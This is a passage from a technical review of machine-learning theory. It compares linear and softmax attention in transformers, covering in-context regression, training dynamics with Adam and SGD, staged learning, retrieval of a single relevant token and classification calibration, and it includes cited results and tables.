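He and colleagues describe the change from one head to two as a change from a nonparametric predictor, which assumes no particular form for the rule, to a parametric one. The algorithms differ, but for Gaussian inputs they differ less than this description suggests. Averaged over prompts, the single head's prediction is also close to a multiple of w·x. The single head does worse because it has extra random error, but in both cases the error falls roughly in proportion to d/L as prompts get longer. The random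 error vanishes with infinitely long prompts, which is why Boursier and Boyer could match even a single softmax head to linear attention.

Training may leave a second head nearly inactive instead of using it to cancel the first. In the convergence theorem of *Training Dynamics of Multi-Head Softmax Attention for In-Context Learning*, training assigns each task to the head that starts with the largest output weight for it, and the other heads stay nearly inactive on that task. With one task and two heads, the result is still a kernel smoother. The theorem assumes that the key and query scales of each head start equal and positive. By symmetry they stay equal during training, so their product can't become negative and no negative head can form. The random initial weights used by He and colleagues allow either sign. The algorithm that a two-head softmax layer learns therefore depends on its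 initial weights as well as on the task.

### Looking up repeated inputs

Depending on the data, a softmax layer can also learn a completely different solution. Huang, Cheng and Liang (2023), in *In-Context Convergence of Transformers*, drew every input from a fixed set of K orthonormal vectors (length 1 and at right angles to one another). The labels follow a linear rule without noise, and the prompts are long enough that each vector very likely appears many times. They proved that gradient descent trains a single softmax head to put almost all its attention on the examples whose input equals the query, so the layer looks up the answer.

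On this data, the lookup is much better than a gradient step. Suppose there are 10 equally likely inputs, and the query's input appears 7 times among 100 examples instead of the expected 10. A gradient step tuned to the average frequency predicts 70% of the correct value, because its output is proportional to how often the input appeared. A softmax head with scores of 8 for matching examples and 0 for the others puts 99.6% of its weight on the matches and returns nearly the exact label. Huang and colleagues also proved convergence when one input is far more common than the others. In that case, the head learns to answer queries about the common input before the rare ones.

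The value weight was fixed at 1 instead of being trained. Training it could reduce the error only slightly, since the trained layer's error is already close to zero. *One-Layer Transformer Provably Learns One-Nearest Neighbor In Context* (2024) also freezes the value matrix, and its single softmax head learns to copy the label of the nearest example.

Kernel smoother theory explains why the outcome differs for Gaussian regression, where no example matches the query exactly and each label is noisy. A head that concentrates on a few examples copies the noise in their labels. *Training Dynamics of Multi-Head Softmax Attention for In-Context Learning* proves that such concentration is suboptimal and attributes the contrast with Huang and colleagues' result to the orthogonal, noise-free data they used.

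### Prompts longer than those in training

He et al. trained linear and softmax layers on prompts of 40 examples and tested them on prompts of 10 to 100. As prompts grew beyond 40 examples, the error kept falling for softmax layers with one head or several, but began to rise for the linear layer.

The likely cause is that the linear layer's weights included a normalising factor suited to 40 examples. To show the effect, the next table gives expected errors, as a fraction of the signal variance, for predictors tuned to 40 examples under the same conditions as the experiment. These errors are calculated from the known moments of Gaussian inputs, not measured.

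| Examples in test prompt | Linear, factor fixed at 1/40 | Linear, divided by actual length | Centred step, as in two softmax heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.65 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 40 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| 80 | 0.76 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| 100 | 1.62 | 0.07 | 0.07 |

At 100 examples, the linear layer with a fixed factor does worse than always predicting zero, which would give an error of 1. Dividing by the actual prompt length instead removes the problem. The experiment therefore shows a weakness of relaxed linear attention that length-normalised linear attention does not share, and gives no reason to think the exponential itself helps with longer prompts.

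Softmax adapts only partly to the new length because its step size stays at about 0.88, which is right for 40 examples but too small for 1,000. As prompts grow, the two-head layer's predictions approach 88% of the correct value, leaving an error of about 1.5% of the signal variance.

### Depth, feed-forward blocks and LayerNorm

Full transformers stack many attention layers with feed-forward blocks between them. With these additions, linear and softmax models reach similar losses on regression, but it is harder to tell what the attention layers have learned.

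Goel, Kohli and Somvanshi (2026), in *In-Context Learning in Linear vs. Quadratic Attention Models*, trained linear and softmax ("quadratic") attention models with feed-forward blocks and four heads per layer on noise-free regression, with 10 examples in 5 dimensions. Their linear model uses the square of ReLU as its kernel feature map. They first tried using the queries and keys unchanged, as theorists do, but this allows negative weights, and they abandoned it.

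| Layers | Softmax test loss | Kernelised linear test loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.818 | 0.743 |
| 3 | 0.089 | 0.096 |
| 6 | 0.037 | 0.030 |

A loss of 1 corresponds to always predicting zero. Goel and colleagues write that softmax did slightly better with one layer, but by their own numbers the linear model did better. With six layers the difference was within measurement uncertainty. The three- and six-layer linear models also needed fewer training prompts than the softmax models to get 90% of the way to their final loss (480,000 versus 800,000 for six layers). But the two kinds of model used different learning rates and batch sizes, and the softmax models had 4 to 17 times as many parameters, so this is weak evidence about attention itself.

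Goel and colleagues attribute the poor one-layer results to the fact that one layer can perform only one gradient step. But the best single step would have a loss of 6/16, or 0.375, on this task, about half that of either one-layer model. The format of the prompt is a more likely explanation. If inputs and labels are separate tokens, as in the earlier experiments that Goel and colleagues follow, a model needs one layer to join them before another can take a gradient step. They measured only losses, so their results do not show whether the deeper models learned the same algorithm.

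Von Oswald and colleagues trained a 12-layer network with feed-forward blocks and four linear attention heads per layer, and its behaviour closely resembled 12 steps of GD++.

Feed-forward blocks let such a model fit more functions. If a block turns each input x into features m(x), the linear attention layer after it can take a gradient step on a linear model of those features. Von Oswald and colleagues tested this on sine waves with random amplitudes and phases, using 10 points per prompt. The trained network closely matched a feed-forward network trained so that one gradient step on its output layer would fit the curve.

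Much of a full transformer's performance may not depend on learned attention. In *Context-Scaling versus Task-Scaling in In-Context Learning*, Abedsoltan, Radhakrishnan and colleagues (2024) fixed every key, query and value matrix of a GPT-2-style model at the identity. They also replaced the softmax with a rule that divides the raw dot products by the sum of their absolute values. Only the rest of the network, mainly the feed-forward blocks, could learn. This model performed about as well as a standard GPT-2 architecture on linear regression with one or two noise levels, and on several non-linear tasks. Attention was still essential, because feed-forward networks that received the whole prompt as one long vector did not improve with more examples. Even with identity matrices, attention can supply a gradient step or a similar summary of the examples, which the feed-forward blocks then refine.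 A match in loss between full linear and softmax models is therefore poor evidence that their attention heads learned the same thing.

LayerNorm, which shifts and rescales each token to a standard mean and variance, had a less favourable effect when von Oswald and colleagues added it to linear attention in networks of one and two layers. The losses rose above those of one or two gradient steps, the match with gradient descent got worse, and extra heads did not help much. The researchers suggest that LayerNorm discards information about inputs and labels. For example, it maps the tokens (1, 0, 3) and (2, 0, 6) to the same vector, although the second has an input and a label twice as large. The same property helped on prompts with much larger inputs than in training, where the LayerNorm networks did better than gradient descent. Von Oswald and colleagues speculate that softmax and LayerNorm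 do negligible harm to performance in deep, wide transformers.

### Repeating the step

Another test is to use the learned step many times. Takanami and Pehlevan (2026), in *An Asymptotic Theory of Chain-of-Thought in In-Context Learning*, model chain of thought, the intermediate steps that a language model writes before its answer, as a series of estimates of the rule w. The layer adds each new estimate ŵ to the prompt and uses it to compute the next:

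ŵ ← ŵ − (D/L) A Σᵢ (ŵ·xᵢ − yᵢ) xᵢ.

Each step is a preconditioned gradient descent step. D is the number of input dimensions, and A is a matrix that a linear attention layer learns from a limited number of training tasks.

Their theory predicts how the error changes with the number of steps. With enough training tasks and more examples than dimensions, the error falls exponentially to zero. With fewer examples than dimensions, it levels off, because the prompt doesn't determine the rule. With half as many examples as dimensions, for instance, half of the initial error remains even after unlimited training. With too few training tasks, the error eventually grows, because A is inaccurate and each step amplifies the inaccuracy. Takanami and Pehlevan call this overthinking. For noise-free labels and twice as many examples as dimensions, the predicted threshold for avoiding it is 3.5 training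 tasks per dimension, or 175 tasks in 50 dimensions.

Takanami and Pehlevan then trained a softmax attention model on the task in 50 dimensions and ran it for up to 20 steps. They found the same three kinds of behaviour, and the linear theory broadly predicted how these depended on the numbers of tasks and examples. The theory therefore predicted when further steps would help the softmax model, but not how quickly. Where the error fell, it fell more gradually than in a fully trained linear model, whose decline was close to exponential. They suggest this may be because the softmax normalisation limits the size of each update.

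## Does a linear-attention model train the way a softmax transformer does?

After training, a two-head softmax layer computes nearly the same regression predictor as a linear-attention layer, but linear models may still be a poor guide to how softmax models train.

### Five features of transformer training

Most practitioners train transformers with Adam, which adapts the step size for each weight to its recent gradients. Plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which uses one learning rate for all weights, does much worse on transformers, though not on convolutional networks for images. *Linear attention is (maybe) all you need (to understand transformer optimization)* (Ahn, Yun and colleagues, 2023) tests whether a tiny linear model reproduces this gap and four other features previously measured in full transformers.

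Their model had three layers of length-normalised linear attention and no feed-forward blocks, with a single matrix in place of the product of the key and query matrices. They trained it on in-context regression with five-dimensional inputs in three settings: 20 Gaussian examples per prompt, 5 Gaussian examples, and 20 examples whose lengths had a heavy-tailed distribution. In each setting they chose the best of ten learning rates for each optimiser and ran six random seeds. Adam beat SGD in all three settings, though the margin varied.

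The second feature is heavy-tailed gradient noise. An optimiser estimates the gradient from a small batch of data, and in transformers very large estimation errors are more common than under a Gaussian distribution. The linear model showed the same heavy tails at the start of training. A one-dimensional case suggests that they come from multiplying random numbers, which doesn't require softmax. For a single linear layer with its key-query weight at zero and a long prompt of standard normal inputs, the gradient from one prompt is proportional to w²x², where w is the rule and x the new input. If w is also standard normal, about 1.6% of prompts give a gradient more than ten times the average. A Gaussian with the same mean and variance would exceed that level less than a twentieth as often.

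Third, the loss is poorly conditioned: it curves far more steeply in some directions than in others, which forces SGD to take small steps. The robust condition number, which measures this, is the largest curvature divided by the median curvature. It tends to be higher along SGD's path than along Adam's. The table gives the ratio between the two paths' condition numbers, with published ratios for three layers of a full transformer.

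| Model | Ratio at step 750 | Ratio at step 1,250 |
|---|---|---|
| Full transformer, layer 15 | 1.65 | 2.01 |
| Full transformer, layer 17 | 1.91 | 1.43 |
| Full transformer, layer 22 | 3.54 | 2.28 |
| Linear, 20 Gaussian examples | 1.76 | 1.58 |
| Linear, 5 Gaussian examples | 3.14 | 5.98 |
| Linear, 20 heavy-tailed examples | 9.57 | 6.53 |

The values are of similar size, but the 9.57 has a standard deviation of 13.3.

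The remaining two features are that the loss curves less along Adam's steps than along SGD's, and that the curvature tends to grow with the size of the gradient. The linear model showed both, though the second only "to a certain extent". Other kinds of network also show the second, so we can learn little from it about transformers in particular.

### Where Adam's advantage comes from

Ahn and colleagues compare their regression results with other groups' measurements on full transformers. The two sets of experiments differ in data, depth, feed-forward blocks and attention formula. The similar results show that a model can have all five features without a softmax, but not that the features have the same causes in both kinds of model.

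Heavy-tailed noise is probably not the main cause of Adam's advantage over SGD. Ahn and colleagues compared inputs of length 1 with inputs of random length. The mean squared length was 1 in both cases, but half of the random-length inputs had a squared length below about 0.006. The random-length inputs made the gradient noise heavier-tailed and slowed both optimisers, but Adam's relative advantage barely changed. Kunstner and colleagues had already found that Adam still beats SGD on full transformers when every step uses the whole dataset, which removes the noise.

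*Is your batch size the problem?* (2025) reviews several rival explanations. One is class imbalance, because the gap appears when some classes are much more common than others, as words are in text, and vanishes on balanced data. That can't be the cause in linear regression, which has no classes. *Gradient Heterogeneity Complements Hessian Heterogeneity in Transformer Optimization* (2025) instead points to large differences in gradient and curvature between groups of weights. It finds that the gradient differences are especially large in transformers that apply LayerNorm after each residual connection, but Ahn and colleagues' model has no LayerNorm.

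The gap between Adam and SGD can also appear in models without attention. *Beyond a Single Explanation of the Adam–SGD Gap* (2026) replaced every softmax attention layer of a GPT model with gated convolutions, which mix neighbouring tokens without queries or keys. Adam still outperformed SGD by a wide margin on web text. If a linear-attention model reproduces Adam's advantage, that is therefore only weak evidence that it trains like a softmax transformer.

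Ahn and colleagues found that, on their regression task, the loss of a three-layer linear transformer fell much faster than that of a three-layer softmax transformer.

### One sudden drop or several

The model of Ahn and colleagues merges the key and query matrices into one, as many theoretical models do. Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning in Linear Attention*, found that this convenience changes how a model learns. Write β = (1/N) Σᵢ yᵢxᵢ for the correlation between inputs and labels in a prompt of N examples. With a merged matrix U_h in each head h, a linear attention layer predicts

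ŷ = Σ_h v_h β·(U_h x),

where v_h is the head's value weight. With separate key and query vectors k_h and q_h, which is the simplest case of separate matrices, it predicts

ŷ = Σ_h v_h (β·k_h)(q_h·x).

With enough heads, the two forms can represent the same predictors. When trained from small weights, both also reach the same solution, the preconditioned gradient step that is optimal for a single linear layer. But the merged form's loss stays on one long plateau and then drops abruptly as the model learns the whole task, while the separate form's loss goes through a series of plateaus and drops.

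The difference comes from how weights grow near zero. A weight's gradient is proportional to the other weights that multiply it. A merged head is a product of two factors, so if both have size r, r grows at a rate proportional to itself, and so exponentially. Because one value weight multiplies the whole matrix U_h, all directions of the input start growing together.

A separate head is a product of three factors. If all three have size r and the head is aligned with a direction in which the inputs have variance λ, then early in training, with time in suitable units,

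dr/dt = λ²r², which gives r(t) = r₀ / (1 − λ²r₀t).

This stays small for a long time and then shoots up near t = 1/(λ²r₀), so a small lead becomes a large one. If two heads aligned with the same direction start at 0.010 and 0.009, the second is still at 0.083 when the first reaches 1. Under exponential growth, it would be at 0.9. One head therefore learns a direction while the others stay small.

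The model learns the principal components of the inputs in order of variance, largest first. Zhang and colleagues trained a layer with four such heads on prompts of 31 examples, with variances of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 along the four components. The table applies their formula for the loss on each plateau and the 1/λ² rule for how long a component takes to learn from the start of training.

| Components learned | Loss | Time to learn the next component, relative to the first |
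|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.64 | 1.8 |
| 2 | 0.38 | 4 |
| 3 | 0.21 | 16 |
| 4 | 0.14 | – |

The plateaus in their simulations matched the predicted losses well. On each plateau, the layer approximately performs principal component regression, fitting the rule using only the input components it has learned so far. A partly trained model can therefore use a different algorithm from the one it uses at the end of training.

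The plateaus are saddle points, where the gradient is nearly zero but some direction still leads downhill. Ribot, Alexandr and Seigal (2026) prove in *Do Neural Models Prefer Their Submodels?* that lower-rank versions of a linear attention layer usually don't contain local minima of the loss for typical targets. If training stays near a lower-rank solution for a long time, something else must be the cause, such as the training dynamics.

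Real heads have key and query matrices of higher rank, which reduces the number of stages. Once a head's value weight has grown, it speeds up learning for every other key-query pair in that head. With eight-dimensional inputs, Zhang and colleagues saw clear plateaus when the model had learned 0, 2, 4 and 6 components for rank-2 heads, and only at 0 and 4 for rank-4 heads.

### The same contrast with softmax

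Zhang and colleagues then added the softmax and changed nothing else. Across six random starts, softmax layers with a merged matrix again showed one abrupt drop in loss, and layers with separate key and query vectors showed several, with phases of much slower training in between. The check is qualitative and covers one small task, but it separates the effects of the two simplifications. Merging the key and query matrices replaced the several drops with one, whether or not the layer had a softmax.

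Merging the matrices may therefore make a theory's predictions about training less accurate than dropping the softmax would. Boursier and Boyer's training theorem, for instance, compares softmax and linear layers that both use a merged matrix, so it can't show this kind of staged learning.

Ahn and colleagues had also tried separate matrices and found the loss curve "largely similar". This need not conflict with the other finding, because their inputs varied equally in all directions, so no component started with an advantage. The contrast also fades with higher-rank heads or larger initial weights. With large enough initial weights, the loss of Zhang and colleagues' linear layers decayed smoothly, without plateaus. Intermediate initial weights gave a mixture of plateaus and smooth decay, which is closer to what researchers see in practice.

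He and colleagues saw the key-query scales in softmax heads shrink late in training. This shrinking has no counterpart in a linear layer, because the layer's loss does not favor small scores.

### The optimiser matters too

The prediction that learning happens in stages assumes plain gradient descent. In *To Use or not to Use Muon*, Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026) repeated the analysis for a simplified version of Muon, an optimiser that rescales each weight matrix's update to have the same size in every direction. With this optimiser, a linear attention layer learns all its heads at once. The time to learn a component with variance λ is proportional to λ^(−1/3) instead of λ^(−2), so a component with a quarter of the variance takes 1.6 times as long instead of 16 times.

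The softmax experiment trained a two-layer transformer with two heads per layer to continue sequences that step around a circle of eight numbers, such as 1, 3, 5, 7, 1. Training covered steps of 1, 2, 3, −1 and −3, and the test used −2. The SGD-trained model handled −2 almost as well as 2, while the Muon-trained model did poorly on it. The Muon-trained model also used both heads more equally than the SGD-trained model, which relied more on one. These results fit the linear theory but support it only indirectly, because the trained weights don't show the order in which the heads developed.

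### Predictions that carry over to softmax

Other comparisons also find that linear and softmax models behave similarly during training but differ in timing. *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?* (2025) trained small linear transformers on a synthetic sequence task. Before the loss suddenly dropped, the models tended to repeat tokens, and their internal vectors for different positions became nearly alike. Softmax models did the same, but their plateau lasted longer.

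*Critical Windows of Complexity Control* (2026) used a linear attention model to prove that a limited period of training, a "critical window", influences whether a transformer learns to reason or to memorise. Its experiments also found the window in full softmax transformers, but the proof doesn't extend to them because the softmax couples the query, key and value weights in ways that break one of the proof's main steps.

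A training proof can keep the softmax when the tokens are Gaussian. Goel, Soltanolkotabi and Bartlett (2026), in *Training Dynamics of Softmax Self-Attention*, study a multilayer softmax network that learns one fixed linear rule, which is not an in-context task. As the number of tokens grows, each layer approaches a linear map. In suitable coordinates, training then amounts to fitting a target matrix with a sum of terms, one per layer, each the product of two matrices. They prove fast convergence for an optimiser designed for those coordinates, but not for ordinary gradient descent. Their model also merges the key and query matrices.

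### A prediction that fails

The staged account of linear attention relies on a few heads having large weights at each saddle while the rest are near zero (Zhang, Saxe and Latham, 2025, *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures*). A linear head with zero key and query weights outputs zero, so its value weight gets no gradient. A softmax head with the same weights still outputs the average value, so its value weight starts learning immediately if that average helps with the task. The average doesn't help in regression with mean-zero inputs, which probably explains why the regression check succeeded.

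The average is useful in the copy task that Lavie, Fischer and colleagues (2026) studied in *Phase Transitions in Attention*. The model reads a sequence of random tokens and at each position has to output the previous token. Knowing which tokens are common in the sequence already improves the guess. Lavie and colleagues calculated which attention pattern is most probable after training on P sequences, given the data and a prior distribution over the weights. They compared the result to networks trained with Adam on sequences of 25 tokens from a vocabulary of 5.

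| Training sequences P | Linear attention | Softmax attention |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | Contributes nothing | Attends to all tokens equally |
| 100 | Attends to all tokens equally | Attends to all tokens equally |
| About 300 | Copying begins to appear gradually | Jumps to copying |
| 800 | Copies the previous token | Copies the previous token |

Softmax attention starts at the average and stays there until the copying solution becomes more probable, then jumps to it. Linear attention has to learn the average first, and then shifts smoothly from averaging to copying. The theory and the trained networks agreed closely, but for linear attention Lavie and colleagues reported only the runs that reached the best solution, as all the softmax runs did.

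The amount of training data needed also scales differently. For sequences of length L and a vocabulary of size V, the number of training sequences needed for copying is proportional to L^(3/2)V^(1/2) under linear attention and to L·ln(L)² under softmax. The difference only shows at long lengths. By these formulas, going from 25 to 100 tokens multiplies both requirements by about 8, but going from 100 to 10,000 multiplies the requirement by 1,000 under linear attention and by 400 under softmax.

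The jump occurs as the amount of training data increases, which differs from a jump during a single training run. It still matters for predicting new abilities. Lavie and colleagues point out that the softmax model shows no warning sign before it starts to copy, whereas the linear model changes gradually, so researchers could track the ability before it is complete.

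## On which tasks does linear attention mispredict softmax attention?

Linear attention mispredicts softmax attention when the answer depends on a few tokens among many, such as when a model looks up a fact stated earlier in its prompt. It also fails on some curved functions, though this is partly due to the missing average value, not the missing exponential. There is less evidence on classification, but it shows that the two kinds of attention respond to data in related ways and differ in how extreme their predictions are.

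### Finding one relevant token

Duranthon and colleagues modeled retrieval with a simple task called single-location regression. Each prompt contains L random tokens, and its label is a linear function of just one of them. The position of that token changes from prompt to prompt, but the token can be identified by its component along a hidden direction, written χᵢ for token i. This direction and the linear function are the same in all prompts, so a model can learn both in training, while it has to find the position from the prompt itself.

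The task has two versions. In the spiked version, χ has mean 0 for the irrelevant tokens and mean √ν for the relevant one, with variance 1 in both cases, and ν is called the signal strength. In the maximum version, all the tokens come from the same distribution, and the relevant one is simply the token with the largest χ. (At finite ν, the choice is random but favours large χ.)

A softmax head can solve the spiked version as well as any predictor can. A token with component χ is exp(√ν χ − ν/2) times as likely under the relevant token's distribution as under the ordinary one. All positions are equally likely beforehand, so the probability that token i is the relevant one is

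exp(√ν χᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(√ν χⱼ).

The best prediction under squared error is the average of the labels that each token would imply, weighted by the probabilities above. This is softmax attention with scores √ν χᵢ, so a softmax head with the right weights achieves the Bayes risk. The match is exact partly because the task uses Gaussian tokens, which make the odds exponential in χ. With other token distributions, softmax might be only a good approximation.

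A linear head has to weight the candidates by a linear function of χ. If a head gives token i the weight uᵢ and its values have the best possible scale, its risk is

1 − (average weight of the relevant token)² / (average sum of all squared weights).

The labels have variance 1, so always predicting zero has a risk of 1. For the plain relaxed form, uᵢ = χᵢ. The relevant token's average weight is then √ν and the squared weights sum to L + ν on average, which gives a risk of L/(L + ν). Duranthon and colleagues analyse the variant with weight 1 + score, for which the risk is

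L(L − 1) / (L² + ν(L − 1)).

| Tokens L | Signal strength ν | Relaxed form | With weight 1 + score | Softmax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 0.50 | 0.47 | about 0.11 |
| 10 | 100 | 0.09 | 0.09 | below 10⁻¹⁰ |
| 100 | 100 | 0.50 | 0.50 | below 10⁻⁹ |
| 1,000 | 100 | 0.91 | 0.91 | below 10⁻⁸ |

The linear figures come from the two formulas, and the softmax figures are estimates and bounds calculated from Gaussian tails. At ν = 100, the relevant token has a χ of about 10, while the others are typically about 1 in size, so it is easy to identify. But a linear head gives it only about ten times the weight of a typical other token, and the contributions of the 999 others together outweigh it. For strong signals, the linear risk falls only as L/ν, so ν must grow in proportion to the prompt length to keep the error constant. Under softmax, the risk falls exponentially in ν.

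The linear head does even worse in the maximum version. If f(L) is the average maximum of L standard normal numbers, its risk in the limit of large ν is 1 − (1 + f(L)²)/L. This is 0.66 for 10 tokens and 0.93 for 100, compared with zero for softmax. Among 100 tokens, the largest χ is about 2.5 on average and the second largest about 2.1, so a linear head gives them similar weights. Multiplying all the scores by a large number makes a softmax head put nearly all of its weight on the largest, even if the lead is small, but it leaves the ratios between a linear head's weights unchanged.

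The linear formulas assume that the learned key direction stays separate from the direction used for the labels. Duranthon and colleagues show that gradient descent preserves this separation, which holds at random starting weights in high dimensions. They also found other minima, where the two directions mix, but these had higher risk.

The plain relaxed form also has a problem in training. Duranthon and colleagues prove that the gradient towards the hidden directions vanishes at a random start if the weight is an odd function of the score, as it is when the weight equals the score. The constant 1 in their variant removes this obstacle but barely changes the risk in the table, so two forms with nearly equal best performance can still differ greatly in how hard they are to train.

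Softmax also keeps its advantage when training data are limited. The team used the replica method, a technique from statistical physics that is not fully rigorous, to predict the test error for three-token prompts when the number of training prompts is proportional to the token dimension. Numerical optimisation agreed closely with the predictions, and softmax had the lower error at every setting tested. Softmax no longer reached the best achievable error, but it came closer as the training set grew.

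### Normalisation and the exponential

Linear attention drops both the exponential and the division by the sum of the weights. Varying the prompt length separates the two effects. When ν = 0, nothing marks the relevant token, so a head can do no better than average the candidate labels. If every prompt has two tokens, linear and softmax attention both have a risk of 0.5. If prompts have one, two or three tokens with equal probability, the average length is still two and the linear risk is still 0.5, but the softmax risk falls to 0.39.

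The linear head uses the same multiplier at every prompt length. The best multiplier in this example is ½, so the head predicts only half the correct value for a one-token prompt, where there is no uncertainty. Softmax divides by the number of tokens when the scores are equal. Length-normalised linear attention would do the same and have the same risk as softmax in this example. Dividing by the length also removed the error of linear regression layers on long prompts.

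Dividing by the length is no longer the right correction when there is a signal to find. In the spiked version at ν = 100, the best multiplier for the relaxed form is √ν/(L + ν), which is 0.091 for 10 tokens and 0.05 for 100. It falls by less than half over this tenfold increase in length, whereas 1/L falls by 90% and a fixed multiplier doesn't change. The softmax denominator depends on the scores as well as the number of tokens, so it can stay almost constant as the length grows once one token dominates.

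Duranthon and colleagues tested two activations between linear and softmax. The first passes each score through an S-shaped function, which makes the weights nonlinear and bounded, but does not divide them by their sum. The second replaces softmax's exponential with softplus, ln(1 + exp(s)), and does divide by the sum, as kernelised linear attention does. The risks of both fell between those of linear and softmax attention. Varying the prompt length hurt the unnormalised version but not the softplus version.

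The softplus version fell further behind softmax as prompts got longer because softplus grows only linearly, rather than exponentially, for large scores. With 1,000 tokens and ν = 100, softplus gives the relevant token only about 2% of the total weight on a typical prompt, however strongly a head scales its scores, whereas softmax can give that token nearly all the weight. Restoring the normalising sum therefore makes a linear model more reliable when prompt lengths vary, but does not let it pick out one token from a long prompt.

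### Functions that are not linear

The exponential also lets a softmax head adjust how far from the query it draws on examples. Collins, Parulekar and colleagues (2024), in *In-Context Learning with Transformers*, trained single heads on regression tasks with noisy labels and input vectors of length 1. On such inputs, a softmax head with key-query scale w is a kernel smoother, and examples further from the query than about 1/√w have little influence. Collins and colleagues call the region within that distance the attention window.

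The best window is narrower when the target function is steeper. Let S be the function's Lipschitz constant, the largest rate at which the label can change as the input moves. A window of radius r includes labels that differ from the correct one by up to about Sr, so a wider window can include labels that are further off, but it also averages away more noise because it contains more examples. The best window is therefore wider when the labels are noisier, and narrower when the prompt is longer, because a longer prompt has more examples close to the query.

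Collins and colleagues proved that training on a wide range of such tasks leads to this compromise. For functions made of two straight pieces that meet at a kink, the best w lies, up to constant factors, between (nS²/σ²)^(1/(d + 2)) and (nS²/σ²)^(2/(d + 2)), where d is the input dimension. With five-dimensional inputs, a tenfold increase in steepness multiplies these bounds by about 1.9 and 3.7. In experiments with both kinked and cosine functions, the learned key-query weights grew with steepness and the number of examples and shrank with noise.

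A transfer experiment suggests that the head learns little about the functions apart from their steepness. Heads trained on linear, kinked or cosine functions, all with S = 1, each did about equally well on all three types. But heads trained on cosines with S = 0.1 or S = 10 did badly on cosines with S = 1, although the head trained on linear functions did well on them. Linear theory would not lead us to expect this pattern, because its learned preconditioner depends on the distribution of the inputs and does not set a window.

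Collins and colleagues also proved that, for the kinked functions, linear attention has an error of order S² however many examples the prompt contains. This error floor comes from a symmetry of the relaxed linear layer. Its prediction changes sign when the query input does, so it cannot represent any part of the function that is the same at x and −x. Each kinked function has two such parts, a random offset and a V-shaped component. In five dimensions, they make up 92% of the label variance in this task, so the linear layer can explain at most 8%.

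Nearly all of the 0.37S² floor comes from the offset, which softmax can pick up from the average value. The floor would drop to about 0.01S² if a linear layer could also add the right constant for each prompt. The theorem is therefore stronger evidence that the average helps than that the window helps. Steep cosines are better evidence for the window. The cosines in the experiments are the same at x and −x, so the relaxed form can explain none of their variation, and a constant offset helps little when they oscillate quickly.

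The proven bound on the windowed softmax head's error shrinks only as n^(−1/(d + 2)) for n examples in d dimensions, so halving the bound in five dimensions takes 128 times as many examples. When the rule is linear, a gradient step uses all the examples and its error falls much faster. Collins and colleagues also studied a single head with its value weight fixed at 1, so their analysis excludes the pair of opposing heads that softmax layers use to imitate a gradient step.

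Some of their findings about softmax heads do carry over to linear attention. When the rule is linear and depends only on certain directions of the input, they proved that the best softmax head ignores all other directions, though only for prompts with noise-free labels and for noisy prompts of two examples. A linear layer should do the same, because weighting examples by their similarity in irrelevant directions only adds noise to its prediction.

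### Joining inputs to labels

When inputs and labels came as separate tokens, von Oswald and colleagues could train their two-layer network only with softmax in the first layer.

The successful network matched one step of gradient descent, not two, which fits the idea that the first layer was used for copying. Training took about ten times as long as with joined tokens, and its speed varied a lot between random initializations. Shortly before the loss dropped to that of gradient descent, the first layer's output for a token began to depend strongly on the next token, while other tokens still had little influence. The team took this as evidence that the layer had learned to copy neighbouring tokens together.

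Von Oswald and colleagues proved that both linear and softmax attention layers can perform this step when each token carries a code for its position. If the codes are orthogonal, a linear head can compare a token's shifted code with all the others and get a dot product of 1 for its neighbour and 0 for the rest. The obstacle in their experiment was therefore learning the solution. Linear models do not always fail to learn it, since Lavie and colleagues found that they learned to copy the previous token on other data.

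With more positions than dimensions, however, the codes cannot all be at right angles, so linear attention, which uses the dot products as weights, can no longer copy a token exactly. Suppose 1,000 positions have random unit-length codes in 64 dimensions. The correct token gets a weight of 1, and the others get weights of about ⅛ in size, with random signs. If the values are unrelated to each other, the unwanted contributions have a combined variance about 16 times that of the wanted value. A softmax head that multiplies the same dot products by 40 gives the correct token a score of 40 and the others scores of about 5 in size, so the correct token gets more than 99.99% of the weight.

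### Classification with noisy labels

In classification, a model has to predict a probability, so its confidence matters as well as its accuracy. *In-context classification* (Rysmakhanov, Letey and colleagues, 2026) studies this for labels of 0 and 1. The probability of a 1 is 1/(1 + exp(−βw·x)), where w is a random direction for each prompt and β sets how reliable the labels are. A length-normalised linear attention layer estimates βw·x, called the true logit, and the same S-shaped function turns this estimate into a probability.

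Their theory splits the estimate into a multiple of the true logit and two kinds of noise. One comes from the limited number of examples in the test prompt. The other comes from the finite set of training prompts, which makes the layer arbitrarily weight some input directions more than others. More training prompts reduce the second kind of noise but don't always improve calibration, the agreement between predicted and actual probabilities. Depending on the amount of data, a layer can be underconfident or overconfident, and its calibration can get worse even as its prediction error falls. The logits of fully trained linear attention layers closely followed the predicted distribution.

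The researchers then trained a standard softmax attention block on inputs with 32 dimensions and β = 4. In all four settings tested, its logits varied noticeably less than the linear theory's and less than the true ones. Longer prompts spread them out and brought them closer to the true logits, as one would expect from the linear account. Which model was better depended on the amount of training data:

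| Training prompts divided by d² | Training prompts | Lower cross-entropy loss |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5,120 | Trained softmax block |
| 20 | 20,480 | Linear theory |

Part of this reversal may come from a peculiarity of the linear model. With too few training prompts, a linear layer can separate the two classes perfectly on its training set, and without regularisation its weights then grow without limit. The researchers give a formula for the number of prompts above which this stops. For β = 4 and long prompts, that threshold is about 4.5d². The setting with 5d² prompts is only just above it, so the linear estimates there are likely to be very noisy.

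The smaller spread of the softmax logits does not necessarily mean that the block is underconfident, because a predictor working from limited evidence should make less extreme predictions than one that knows w. The smaller spread may also come from the training rather than the softmax, since the researchers used weight decay and early stopping, which both tend to keep outputs small. They call the softmax experiments preliminary and present the linear curve as a reference, not a prediction for softmax. Still, the comparison is a reason to avoid using linear theory to predict a softmax model's confidence, even where both respond to longer prompts in the same direction. Other work analyses softmax classification directly, as gradient descent with a kernel.

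### Recall in language models

The weakness in retrieval also appears in much larger language models. Duranthon and colleagues reproduce results from a 2024 study by Shen and colleagues, who trained models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters and compared softmax transformers with models built on kernelised linear attention and with state-space models, which read the input in order and update a summary of fixed size. All the architectures performed similarly on tests of common-sense reasoning and text prediction, but softmax did consistently better on tests that require retrieving a fact hidden in a long, unrelated text.

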